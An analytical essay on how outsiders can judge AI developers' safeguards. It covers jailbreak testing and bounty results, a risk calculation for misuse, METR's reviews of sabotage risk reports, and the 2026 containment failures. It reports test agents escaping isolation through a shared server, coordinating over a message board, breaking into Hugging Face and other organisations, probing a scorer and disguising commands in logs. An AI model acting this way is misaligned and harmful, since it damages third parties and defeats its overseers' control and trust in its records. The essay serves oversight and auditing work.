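Refusal training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Developers also add *classifiers*, separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Account checks make it harder for a banned user to return. Offline monitoring searches past conversations for attacks that got through, using classifiers that can be slower and more accurate because nobody is waiting for an answer. When staff find an attack, they can generate variations on it and retrain the classifiers to block them all.

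A *jailbreak* is a technique that gets the model to answer a request these controls should block. A *universal jailbreak* works on most of the dangerous questions in a subject, so its user does not need a new technique for each one.

| Control | What a developer can test before release | What only real use reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | How often the model refuses known kinds of dangerous request | New techniques that spread among users |
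| Classifiers | How many known attacks they block, and how many harmless sample requests | How many legitimate users they obstruct |
| Account checks and bans | Whether testers can get back in after a ban | Whether criminals succeed by illegal means that testers may not try |
| Offline monitoring | Whether it flags attacks that testers plant | How often real attacks get through |
| Rapid repair | How long retraining takes, and how well it works on old attacks | Whether staff notice a new attack in time |

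Before release, an auditor can also check that the safeguards were built as designed, for instance by confirming that the classifiers are running in every product that gives customers access to the model.

### The claim behind ASL-3

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. It activated the protections as a precaution because it could not rule out the possibility, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

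Anthropic's policy called for safeguards that made the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model. In its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the company wrote that nobody could yet make confident numerical statements about the risk, so it read the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. It acknowledged that stricter readings were possible. Anthropic wrote the criterion, interpreted it and judged its own safeguards against it. The public version of its argument omits the details of the threat model, so outsiders cannot check whether the paths it chose are the most likely ones.

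Anthropic has published an outline of its threat model. It expected that an attacker without expertise would need weeks or months and would have to ask the model dozens of questions. That attacker would need a universal jailbreak that left the answers accurate and detailed. Anthropic's main claim was that such jailbreaks would be publicly available on no more than about one day in every five to ten.

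Whether that is good enough depends on how much the attacker needs repeated advice. Someone who spends 60 days on the project would have a working jailbreak for between six and 12 of them. If the work keeps raising new problems, long gaps between answers are a serious obstacle. But if one long session could produce a complete plan, the attacker would only have to wait about a week for the next working jailbreak. Anthropic had consulted biosecurity specialists and thought sustained advice was far more useful. However, it wrote that it had no confident view on how likely it was that a single session could produce such a plan, and it left brief interactions out of its main analysis.

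### The evidence in May 2025

Anthropic's best evidence came from a public challenge with an earlier set of classifiers, in which it asked volunteers to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four managed all eight. Anthropic estimated that these four spent an average of 50 hours each, and that none spent less than 33. In an earlier study, 405 invited testers had spent a combined 3,000-plus hours without finding a universal jailbreak that drew out answers as detailed as an unguarded model's.

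The classifiers that Anthropic released with Opus 4 were smaller than those in the challenge, and Anthropic had tuned them to block fewer harmless requests, so they might be easier to defeat. They also initially covered only biological weapons, whereas the challenge had asked about chemical ones. Anthropic listed both differences as limitations and warned that attackers would adapt.

For the release candidate, Anthropic relied more on automated tests. Its staff applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 biology questions to produce about 10,000 examples, and the system blocked 99.7% of them. About 30 got through, and an attacker needs only one technique that keeps working. In another test, the new system blocked 98.3% of a collection of attacks that had succeeded against an early version, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of human testing. This is good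 evidence that Anthropic had not made the classifiers worse against old attacks, but weak evidence about attacks that people would design against the new classifiers.

Before the new classifiers were released, HackerOne ran a *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders who report weaknesses, with the classifiers guarding an older model. Anthropic offered up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, or up to $520 an hour for a skilled tester who needs 50 hours. The bounty and other testing revealed a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had remedies for all of them.

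A small trial tested one of those jailbreaks. Twenty-four people with scientific training but no biology experience had two or three days to write a plan for acquiring a virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied the jailbreak. Those with the unguarded model did significantly better than both other groups. The jailbreak group did about as well as the internet group, which suggests that this jailbreak made the model much less useful. But a comparison of two groups of eight would miss a real difference of one standard deviation more than half the time, so the jailbreak may still have helped somewhat. Anthropic cautioned against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade the answers as much.

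Anthropic tested its repair process on about 16,000 old attack prompts, which it split by date. After training on variations of the earlier half, the classifiers let through 0.53% of the later half instead of 11%. Building a new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, though putting it into service could take days. On one set of harmless biology questions, the false alarm rate rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

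This evidence supports the claim that finding a universal jailbreak had become difficult. The figure of one day in five to ten is much less well supported, because it also depends on how many people would search, how many would publish what they found, and how quickly Anthropic would notice. In May 2025 nobody had data on any of these for the released system. Anthropic planned to collect this data through monitoring and threat intelligence, to act within 30 days on any change that could materially weaken its argument, and to reassess the full case at least once a year. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) later introduced regular risk reports, with provisions for external review.

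### From testers' hours to expected harm

Three months earlier, AISI had published a more general five-step procedure, *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve and against whom, describes the safeguards, gathers evidence of how well they work, plans how to keep checking them after release, and explains why all of this is sufficient. Anthropic's report covers the same steps. The last step is the hardest, because it isn't obvious whether 50 hours of effort is enough.

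Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) tried to fill that gap with a calculation in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Three of them worked at AISI. In their example, a hypothetical developer wants to show that releasing an AI assistant adds less than a set amount of expected harm.

The developer has specialists write a representative set of dangerous requests. A *red team*, a group paid to attack the safeguards, then tries to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many requests each member has gotten answered after each hour of work. An answer counts as 1 if it is as useful as an unguarded model's and 0 if it is useless. Banning testers' accounts would keep interrupting the experiment, so the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds the time that a separate team needed to get a new one.

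The result is a curve, E(r), for the total time needed to get past the safeguards on r requests. The next step is to see what that delay does to an attacker's chances. For each of three situations (no assistant, an unguarded assistant and a guarded one), the yearly risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average harm if one succeeds, f(t) describes how long attackers keep going, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Specialists have to estimate all of these, using the model's capability tests for the unguarded case. The red team's curve supplies the guarded case through

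p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

where Q is the number of useful requests an attacker makes per day with an unguarded model. In words, the attacker makes the same progress but takes longer because of the time spent on jailbreaks. The added risk, or *uplift*, is R with the guarded assistant minus R with no assistant.

Suppose ten novices a year attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people, and the developer's limit is 20 additional expected deaths a year. With an unguarded model, an attacker makes two useful requests a day. The red team needs an extra day and a half per request to get past the safeguards. Two requests then take four days instead of one, so an attacker who persists for 60 days gets only as far as they would in 15 days with an unguarded model.

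| Days before the attacker gives up | Attempts per year | Chance of success, no assistant | Unguarded assistant | Guarded assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 | 0 | 1% | 0 |
| 60 | 3 | 0 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 120 | 1 | 0.2% | 10% | 1% |
| Expected successes per year | | 0.002 | 0.28 | 0.013 |

The unguarded assistant adds 0.278 successful attacks a year, or 278 expected deaths. The guarded one adds 0.011, or 11 expected deaths, which is within the limit. All these inputs are invented, but they show how the method works. The safeguards reduce the risk only because most attackers give up before making enough progress, and they never make an attack impossible.

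### Which assumptions carry the result

The risk estimate depends on the red team's skill. If real attackers needed only half a day per request, a third of the testers' time, every two requests would take two days instead of four. Expected successes would rise to 0.076 a year and the added deaths to 74, well over the limit. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testers to be more skilled than the novices they stand in for and to have at least the same information and resources. Their contractors earn a bonus for raising the risk estimate, own no shares in the developer, and are removed if they do much worse than their colleagues.

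The number of attempts is a weaker point because testing the safeguards cannot measure it. The model holds this number fixed, but a helpful assistant might encourage people who would otherwise never have tried. If releasing the guarded assistant doubled the number of attempts in the example, it would add 24 deaths instead of 11, and the developer would exceed its limit with the same safeguards.

The calculation also treats attempts as independent, but a published universal jailbreak would help every attacker at once. That would be a common-cause failure, like a fault in the shared parts of the UK EPR's control system. The method suits only slow attacks, because it assumes that nobody succeeds in under two weeks. Clymer and colleagues left open how to handle harms that need only a few requests.

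They also claimed that the model behaves in testing as it does in use, arguing in part that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. That argument is harder to accept now than it was in 2025. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than the previous version, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the model's system card (the safety document a developer publishes with a model). A model that recognises tests would not necessarily help a real attacker more readily, but a developer who makes the same claim now needs better support for it.

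Clymer and colleagues said that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and that some of its assumptions are false but all can be made cautious. Too much caution also has a drawback, because people may stop believing a developer that keeps raising false alarms. I would not rely on a figure such as 11 deaths.

The calculation is more useful for showing which inputs could push the risk over the limit, and so where the developer should test harder or add a margin.

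### Updating the estimate after release

Once a model is public, far more people can search for jailbreaks than any developer could hire. Clymer and colleagues propose keeping the red team working throughout deployment, with access to the forums and black markets that attackers use. The developer would update the curve E(r) with each new result and recalculate the risk. If the forecast approaches the limit, the developer would have a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access.

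The month allowed for repair in the numerical example is an arbitrary placeholder, and a developer would have to show that it can notice and repair a failure that fast. If a universal jailbreak removed all the delay, the risk would take time to reach the unguarded level of 278 deaths a year, because attackers would still need weeks to make use of the answers. An immediate jump to that level would mean about 23 deaths in a single month, more than the whole year's limit. In a simulation with their own example figures, Clymer and colleagues found that the risk took three months to cross the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared. A reasonable test before release would be to plant a jailbreak and time how long the developer takes to notice and repair it.

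### What outside testers have measured

UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) covers AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025. The time AISI's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, and the level of protection varied between companies. Several hours is much less than the 33 hours or more in Anthropic's public challenge, although the systems, questions and testers were different.

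In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This matters for any safety case that counts the human hours needed to find a jailbreak, because software, once written, can repeat the search with little human effort. Account bans and monitoring may still stop an automated attack that needs many attempts, so developers have to test those controls together with the classifiers.

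In July 2026, FAR.AI, a security research nonprofit, compared four models under identical conditions (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). It tested each model against 1,000 random combinations of publicly documented attack techniques and 500 expert-guided ones. It counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the dangerous requests in a subject.

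| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | More than $14,200 |

If 1,000 random attacks all fail, the rule for failure-free testing implies a success rate of at most about 1 in 330, but only for random combinations of known techniques. FAR.AI described its standard as a minimum. The comparison also shows the limits of what one developer can do, since an attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok instead. Even if Anthropic's safeguards work perfectly, they may prevent few attacks if a rival's model is nearly as capable and much easier to jailbreak.

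### The newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said its safeguards had become "robust enough for a general release". A public bounty on misuse for cyberattacks drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours. It produced no universal jailbreak, only two that worked on particular, simpler tasks, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. A private bounty with 2,000 submissions produced none. The security firm 10a Labs spent 20 hours trying to make an older model, Opus 4.8, produce ransomware with Fable's safeguards in place, and failed.

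The 1,000 hours of testing are weaker evidence if many people shared them. Nobody in the 2025 challenge succeeded in under 33 hours, so 100 people working ten hours each would all have stopped well before that point. An auditor should ask how long the most persistent testers worked, as well as how many hours were spent in total.

*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a biology classifier flags a request, the system passes it to a less capable model. Anthropic revised these safeguards after release because they were blocking legitimate work. Such a revision can let through attacks that failed in earlier tests, so the developer needs to repeat the attack tests on the new version. In September 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the underlying model could help someone with basic training make a known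 weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports a large improvement in refusal training for GPT-6 Astra, which refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt were independent, an attacker facing only refusal training would still have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. OpenAI also uses classifiers, offline detection and account measures, so the refusal rate does not show how likely an attacker is to defeat the whole system.

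According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can detect high-severity security flaws*, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said that Astra had gone through the White House's voluntary review and that officials had not asked for changes to its safety measures. The lack of a request provides much weaker assurance than a published opinion that the safeguards met a stated criterion.

The gains did not carry over automatically to the next version. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra and its smaller counterpart had become less resistant to jailbreaks during development, and that it had changed which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz credited OpenAI for reporting this plainly but considered the problem only partly solved.

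### Does attack testing measure the testers?

Sceptics object that a red team may fail to break a safeguard because of its own limits, not because the safeguard is strong. Testers may lack skill, run out of time or get bored, and those who work for the developer may not want to delay a release. AISI's automated technique supports the objection, because it defeated systems that had held up well against people. In November 2026, AISI also published a case study on monitors, in which the choice of attack strategy alone could undermine a claim that a monitor was reliable.

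Clymer and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that testers do not have to represent every possible attacker. If the safety case concerns novices and skilled testers fail, that is good evidence that novices working alone would fail too. This holds only until an expert publishes a jailbreak that novices can copy. The developer then depends on its monitoring and repairs, and the original test result is no longer good evidence of what a novice can do.

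Comparisons between models are easier to defend. FAR.AI used the same attacks on all four models, so its testers' limitations cannot easily explain why the attacks succeeded hundreds of times on two models and never on the other two. However, a comparison does not show that the better models are safe enough, and developers can train against any fixed set of public techniques.

The FAA accepted that a lack of failures in its engine tests does not show that a design is ready, and the same applies to jailbreak testing. A report that testers failed to find a jailbreak should therefore state their experience, their access, their pay, the hours each spent and the exact version they attacked. An auditor needs these details to judge which attackers the result covers and how long it is likely to hold.

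## Outside reviews of AI developers' risk reports, and the containment failures of 2026

AI models can also do harm that no user asked for. Developers now run models as *agents*, which work through long tasks by issuing commands on a computer. An agent may take a harmful step because it helps to finish the task. In a *risk report*, a developer argues that its model is unlikely to take such steps, or that staff would catch them in time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has reviewed several of these reports since 2025. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests.

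### Anthropic's first sabotage risk report

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) examined whether the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 might act against the company's intentions in a way that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report as practice for obligations it might later adopt.

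The argument covers nine routes to harm. For example, a model could hide flaws in code, corrupt the training data of its successors, or copy itself out of the company. Three general claims about Claude Opus 4 support the conclusion on every route:

1. The model is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of unsupervised work.
2. It cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks.
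3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one conversation to the next.

The first two claims make this largely an inability case, which the developer has to make again for each more capable model.

### What METR saw and whom it asked

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about two months. METR read the unredacted report, an internal review by another Anthropic team, and samples from earlier tests of the model's behaviour. It also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that nobody had penalised the model for revealing bad intentions in its *chain of thought*, the text it produces while working towards an answer.

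Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Such pressure matters because a model penalised for writing down a bad intention may learn to keep the intention but not write it down. The exchange is the best evidence that the review was useful, because the published argument would otherwise have relied on an answer that Anthropic had not properly checked.

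Most of METR's private evidence still came from the developer's own documents and answers, so a developer determined to mislead METR could probably have done so. To find misstatements, METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's replies to the checklist. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It could not directly verify Anthropic's estimate of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It also considered testing Anthropic's monitoring with its own data, but decided against it because the data did not match the behaviour that Anthropic monitored for.

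A nondisclosure agreement also let Anthropic review METR's text before publication. Anthropic made no changes, and METR said the process had not affected its conclusions.

### Agreement, with three reservations

METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 and its successor Opus 4.1 was low. An earlier draft of its review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones, which METR defined as issues that added real uncertainty to a claim without overturning the report's conclusion. After both sides revised their documents, nine minor and three significant issues remained.

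METR's first reservation was that Opus 4 might pursue a bad goal without writing about it, in which case its chain of thought would reveal little. METR also thought the model might recognise tests and behave well in them, again without writing this down, which would weaken the evidence for the third claim. Finally, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or corrupting training data. METR pointed out that the difficulty depends on the company's precautions, and that current models might manage either if there were none.

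METR's agreement therefore depended heavily on Opus 4's limited abilities and on experience with earlier models. Neither organisation said what probability it meant by "low". For future reports, METR recommended finding ways to estimate an upper bound on the abilities of models that can work for tens or hundreds of hours. It also wanted Anthropic to test its monitors on models deliberately trained to misbehave, or on incidents people had already identified. Those tests would matter more with each new model, as it became harder to argue from limited abilities.

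### The reviews of 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, requires the company in some circumstances to have outside experts review its risk reports, with access to the full or nearly full text.

METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of the sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, and then a revision it received on 3 March. Anthropic showed METR five passages it had redacted from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report, on the danger from models that automate research and development.

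Anthropic planned to update both public reports, and METR expected the new wording to be similar, but not necessarily identical, to what it had seen. METR promised another review if any difference materially affected its opinion. This arrangement lets a developer correct mistakes quickly, but readers have to check that METR's opinion applies to the version they are reading.

*Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, by the nonprofit METR, assessed several companies, going beyond a check of one developer's argument. The companies had no right to approve the industry-level publication, and METR considered this an improvement on earlier arrangements. It also said the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability and called for periodic outside assessment of how all developers use AI internally.

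### The isolation around OpenAI's agents

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block such work in its products. It therefore relied on isolation to keep the agents away from other people's computers.

In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI describes how this was meant to work. Each run had its own container, a closed-off workspace on a shared computer, and OpenAI controlled the container's network access separately. Agents installed the software they needed from a server inside the research environment, so that the containers did not have to contact the public internet. The server ran a third-party program called Artifactory.

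However, the server itself could fetch material from the internet, so anyone who took control of it could reach the internet through it. Many workloads also used the same password for it. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Artifactory does not isolate one user's activity from another's. An agent could leave a message on the server for agents in other containers without exploiting any flaw. To reach the internet, agents had to exploit software flaws that neither OpenAI nor its supplier knew about, and they found several.

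The server was the kind of shared part that worried inspectors of the UK EPR. OpenAI counted on each container being separate from the others and from the internet, and the server could defeat both kinds of separation.

### Two months of warnings

The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

| 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a message asking other agents for a missing file | Nothing recorded |
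| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server | Around this time, an internal team saw agents passing messages and gaining forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the server and scanned the research network | Traced an alert to an ExploitGym run and advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Discovered the takeover, rebuilt the server, blocked the known routes and told the supplier |
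| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again | Restarted cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of more of OpenAI's own systems | Investigated an alert, found the link to Hugging Face and stopped the evaluations |

Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's alert on 19 July concerned activity on its own systems and came eight weeks after agents first reached the internet through the server.

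OpenAI writes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The dates support Axios' account. By 27 June, responders had worked out that agents were using the server to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. On 5 July they found that agents had taken it over, and two days later the company resumed the same kind of test. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or understand its significance at that time. This explains the restart, but it also means that the responders' June findings had not reached the people who needed them.

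### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic's failures seem to have been simpler. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the company disclosed on 30 July that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Software that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Meta has also revealed incidents in which models accessed real organisations during evaluations.

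A cybersecurity test normally gives the model an artificial target and relies on the test environment's settings to confine the model to that target. If those settings were wrong, the fault was that the environment had not been built as designed. At least three months passed between the first faulty evaluation and the disclosure.

### Which checks would have exposed the faults

| Fault | What failed | Check before the run |
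|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's containers shared a server that did not separate its users | Design adequacy | Leave a message from one container and try to read it from another |
| The same server could reach the internet | Design adequacy | Trace every path out, assuming that an agent controls each service along it |
| The server's software granted access that it should have refused | As-built conformity | Have skilled testers and the strongest available models attack the server |
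| OpenAI's staff let runs continue or restart after alerts | Operating effectiveness | Stage an escape and time how long staff take to stop the run |
| Anthropic's test settings allowed access to real organisations | As-built conformity | Try to reach a harmless outside address from inside each environment |

The first and last checks are simple walkthrough tests that take minutes. The second is a review on paper that would have exposed OpenAI's weakness even if nobody had known of a flaw in Artifactory. The third is the least reliable, because testers may miss a flaw that the agents later find. A designer should therefore assume such flaws exist and add a second barrier behind the server.

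A small rehearsal of the evaluation would probably not have been enough. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If one agent in 10,000 escapes, a rehearsal with 100 agents has a 99% chance of no escapes, but a run with 30,000 has a 95% chance of at least one. The agents also shared their discoveries, so one success could help hundreds of others. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and tools it uses in its products can make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems. In this example, a hundredfold reduction would cut the chance of an escape to about 3% per batch of 30,000 agents, but a company running one batch a week would still expect one or two escapes a year.

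OpenAI could also have checked the test itself for impossible tasks. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and many of these may be impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among these 198, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to be discussed. Removing the impossible tasks would have left far fewer agents with a reason to test the isolation, though it would not have repaired it.

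### Reviews that came too late or looked elsewhere

OpenAI's account does not mention any outside review of this isolation before July. METR's reviews of risk reports covered another company's models and mostly examined what those models could do. The nine routes in Anthropic's 2025 report also did not include an attack on an outside company during a test, so a reviewer following that list would have had little reason to inspect the test environment.

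OpenAI's own rules would not have helped much either. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's risk process to released models, and to internal models only in some cases. According to OpenAI, a research model that it never intended to release carried out most of the attack, so a review triggered by public release would never have taken place.

METR argued in 2025 that checks before public release come too late for internal use. By the release date, a developer's staff may have worked with the model for months, given it access to company systems, or used it to help build the next one. A safety review at that point can still protect customers, but harm inside the company may already have happened.

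OpenAI had a milder example of its own, described in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). A limited group was internally using a model trained for long tasks when the company saw failures that its existing pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and it paused access. It restored limited access after building new evaluations and adding monitoring of whole task histories. OpenAI presents this as an argument for releasing models gradually and learning from use. That is reasonable when early mistakes do little harm, as with an engine shutdown that the aircraft survives, but the argument is weaker for models that can break into other companies.

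Earlier checks also create a hazard, because developers can only measure a model's most dangerous abilities by switching some safeguards off. This applies even to tests run as a safety measure, such as ExploitGym, which OpenAI used to find out which safeguards its models would need. Developers therefore need to test the containment before they test the model.

### Six days at OpenAI

After the incident, OpenAI brought in two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. They spent six days on site. The first visit lasted two days, and OpenAI asked them back twice to answer their questions and give them more complete data. METR took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

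The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board and about 1,300 records of individual agents at work. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They disagreed with OpenAI about the motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks online, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to understand how the automated scorer worked. METR's reading seems better supported, because the agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answers, and their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained those answers. If METR is right, hiding the answer keys more carefully would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

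The two accounts also differ on whether the records can be trusted. In about 7% of the records it examined, METR found that an agent had made one command look like another. All were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if they refer to different logs. An auditor who plans to sample such records should first establish whether agents can rewrite them, because if they can, the sample is useless.

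METR was open about the limits of its investigation. It examined the attack and the two weeks before it, but not the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or OpenAI's planned repairs. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though METR said it had noted any omission important to its conclusions. The records were so long that METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled its investigators. METR also acknowledged that it had made some decisions about the text partly to keep developers willing to invite investigators, but it stood by its findings.

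The investigation is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but it does not show that OpenAI's new isolation works. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check key findings and suggest improvements. METR has since called for outsiders to lead or review inquiries into the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 cases in which developers' agents worked against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

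### The pauses

OpenAI shut down the ExploitGym evaluations on 20 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes a wider slowdown in August to the incident and to early evidence that the coming Astra model might reach the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability.

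Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI also tightened isolation and extended automated monitoring to more work in which models use tools. The monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the alert is for a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

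OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim already knowing what to look for. Staff also received an alert on 27 June and let the run continue. They now need a reason to keep a run going after an alert, and that change may therefore matter more than the extra monitoring. An hour would probably have been fast enough in July, when the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines.

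Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026). Those steps reduced exposure while the company worked on its safeguards, but they do not show that it had corrected the settings of every test.

OpenAI's stronger isolation soon failed in at least one place. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that on 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Detection and response worked much better than in June, but containment did not.

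### A safety case before training continues

On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI aspired to documentation that would amount to a safety case, but acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be difficult because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability.

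Bu Shuqing gives the details in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. The safety case has to cover how the developer trains the model to behave well, contains it, and monitors it. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report with an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team must reply. The chief scientist and senior leaders for research and safety then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. A new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to pause all affected runs.

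These rules would have helped in July. The discovery on 5 July that agents had taken over the server would have invalidated any safety case that relied on it. Before restarting, the team would have had to explain why blocking the known routes was enough, and a dissenting colleague could have pointed out that the server was still the only barrier between the agents and the internet. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. The guidelines give auditors enough access to check the case and require the company to publish its findings after serious incidents.

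By November, OpenAI had gone further on containment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training should have no live internet access and that each stage of development needs a safety review before the next begins. The company now uses teams of its strongest models to test containment continually by trying to reach the internet, escape, or contact agents they should be isolated from. This is the right kind of test for the faults of July, and it can be repeated after every change to the system. OpenAI has not said how long these attempts must fail before the containment passes.

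According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, OpenAI proposed at the end of the year that all developers show their safeguards are adequate before their models pass agreed levels of capability. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. Here too, an auditor would not yet have a criterion to apply, because the proposal doesn't set the level that would trigger this check or the standard for passing it.

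## What laws and agreements ask auditors of AI developers to conclude

By December 2026, Illinois had passed a law requiring annual audits of large AI developers, California was setting up a way to approve auditors, and six companies had promised the White House that outsiders would assess their controls. Most of these laws and agreements direct the auditor to assess compliance or implementation effectiveness. An auditor could do all the required work without judging design adequacy, which is whether the controls would be enough if they worked perfectly.

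### Compliance audits in Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, are mainly disclosure laws. Large developers must publish their frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and must report serious incidents. Neither law requires an independent audit, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

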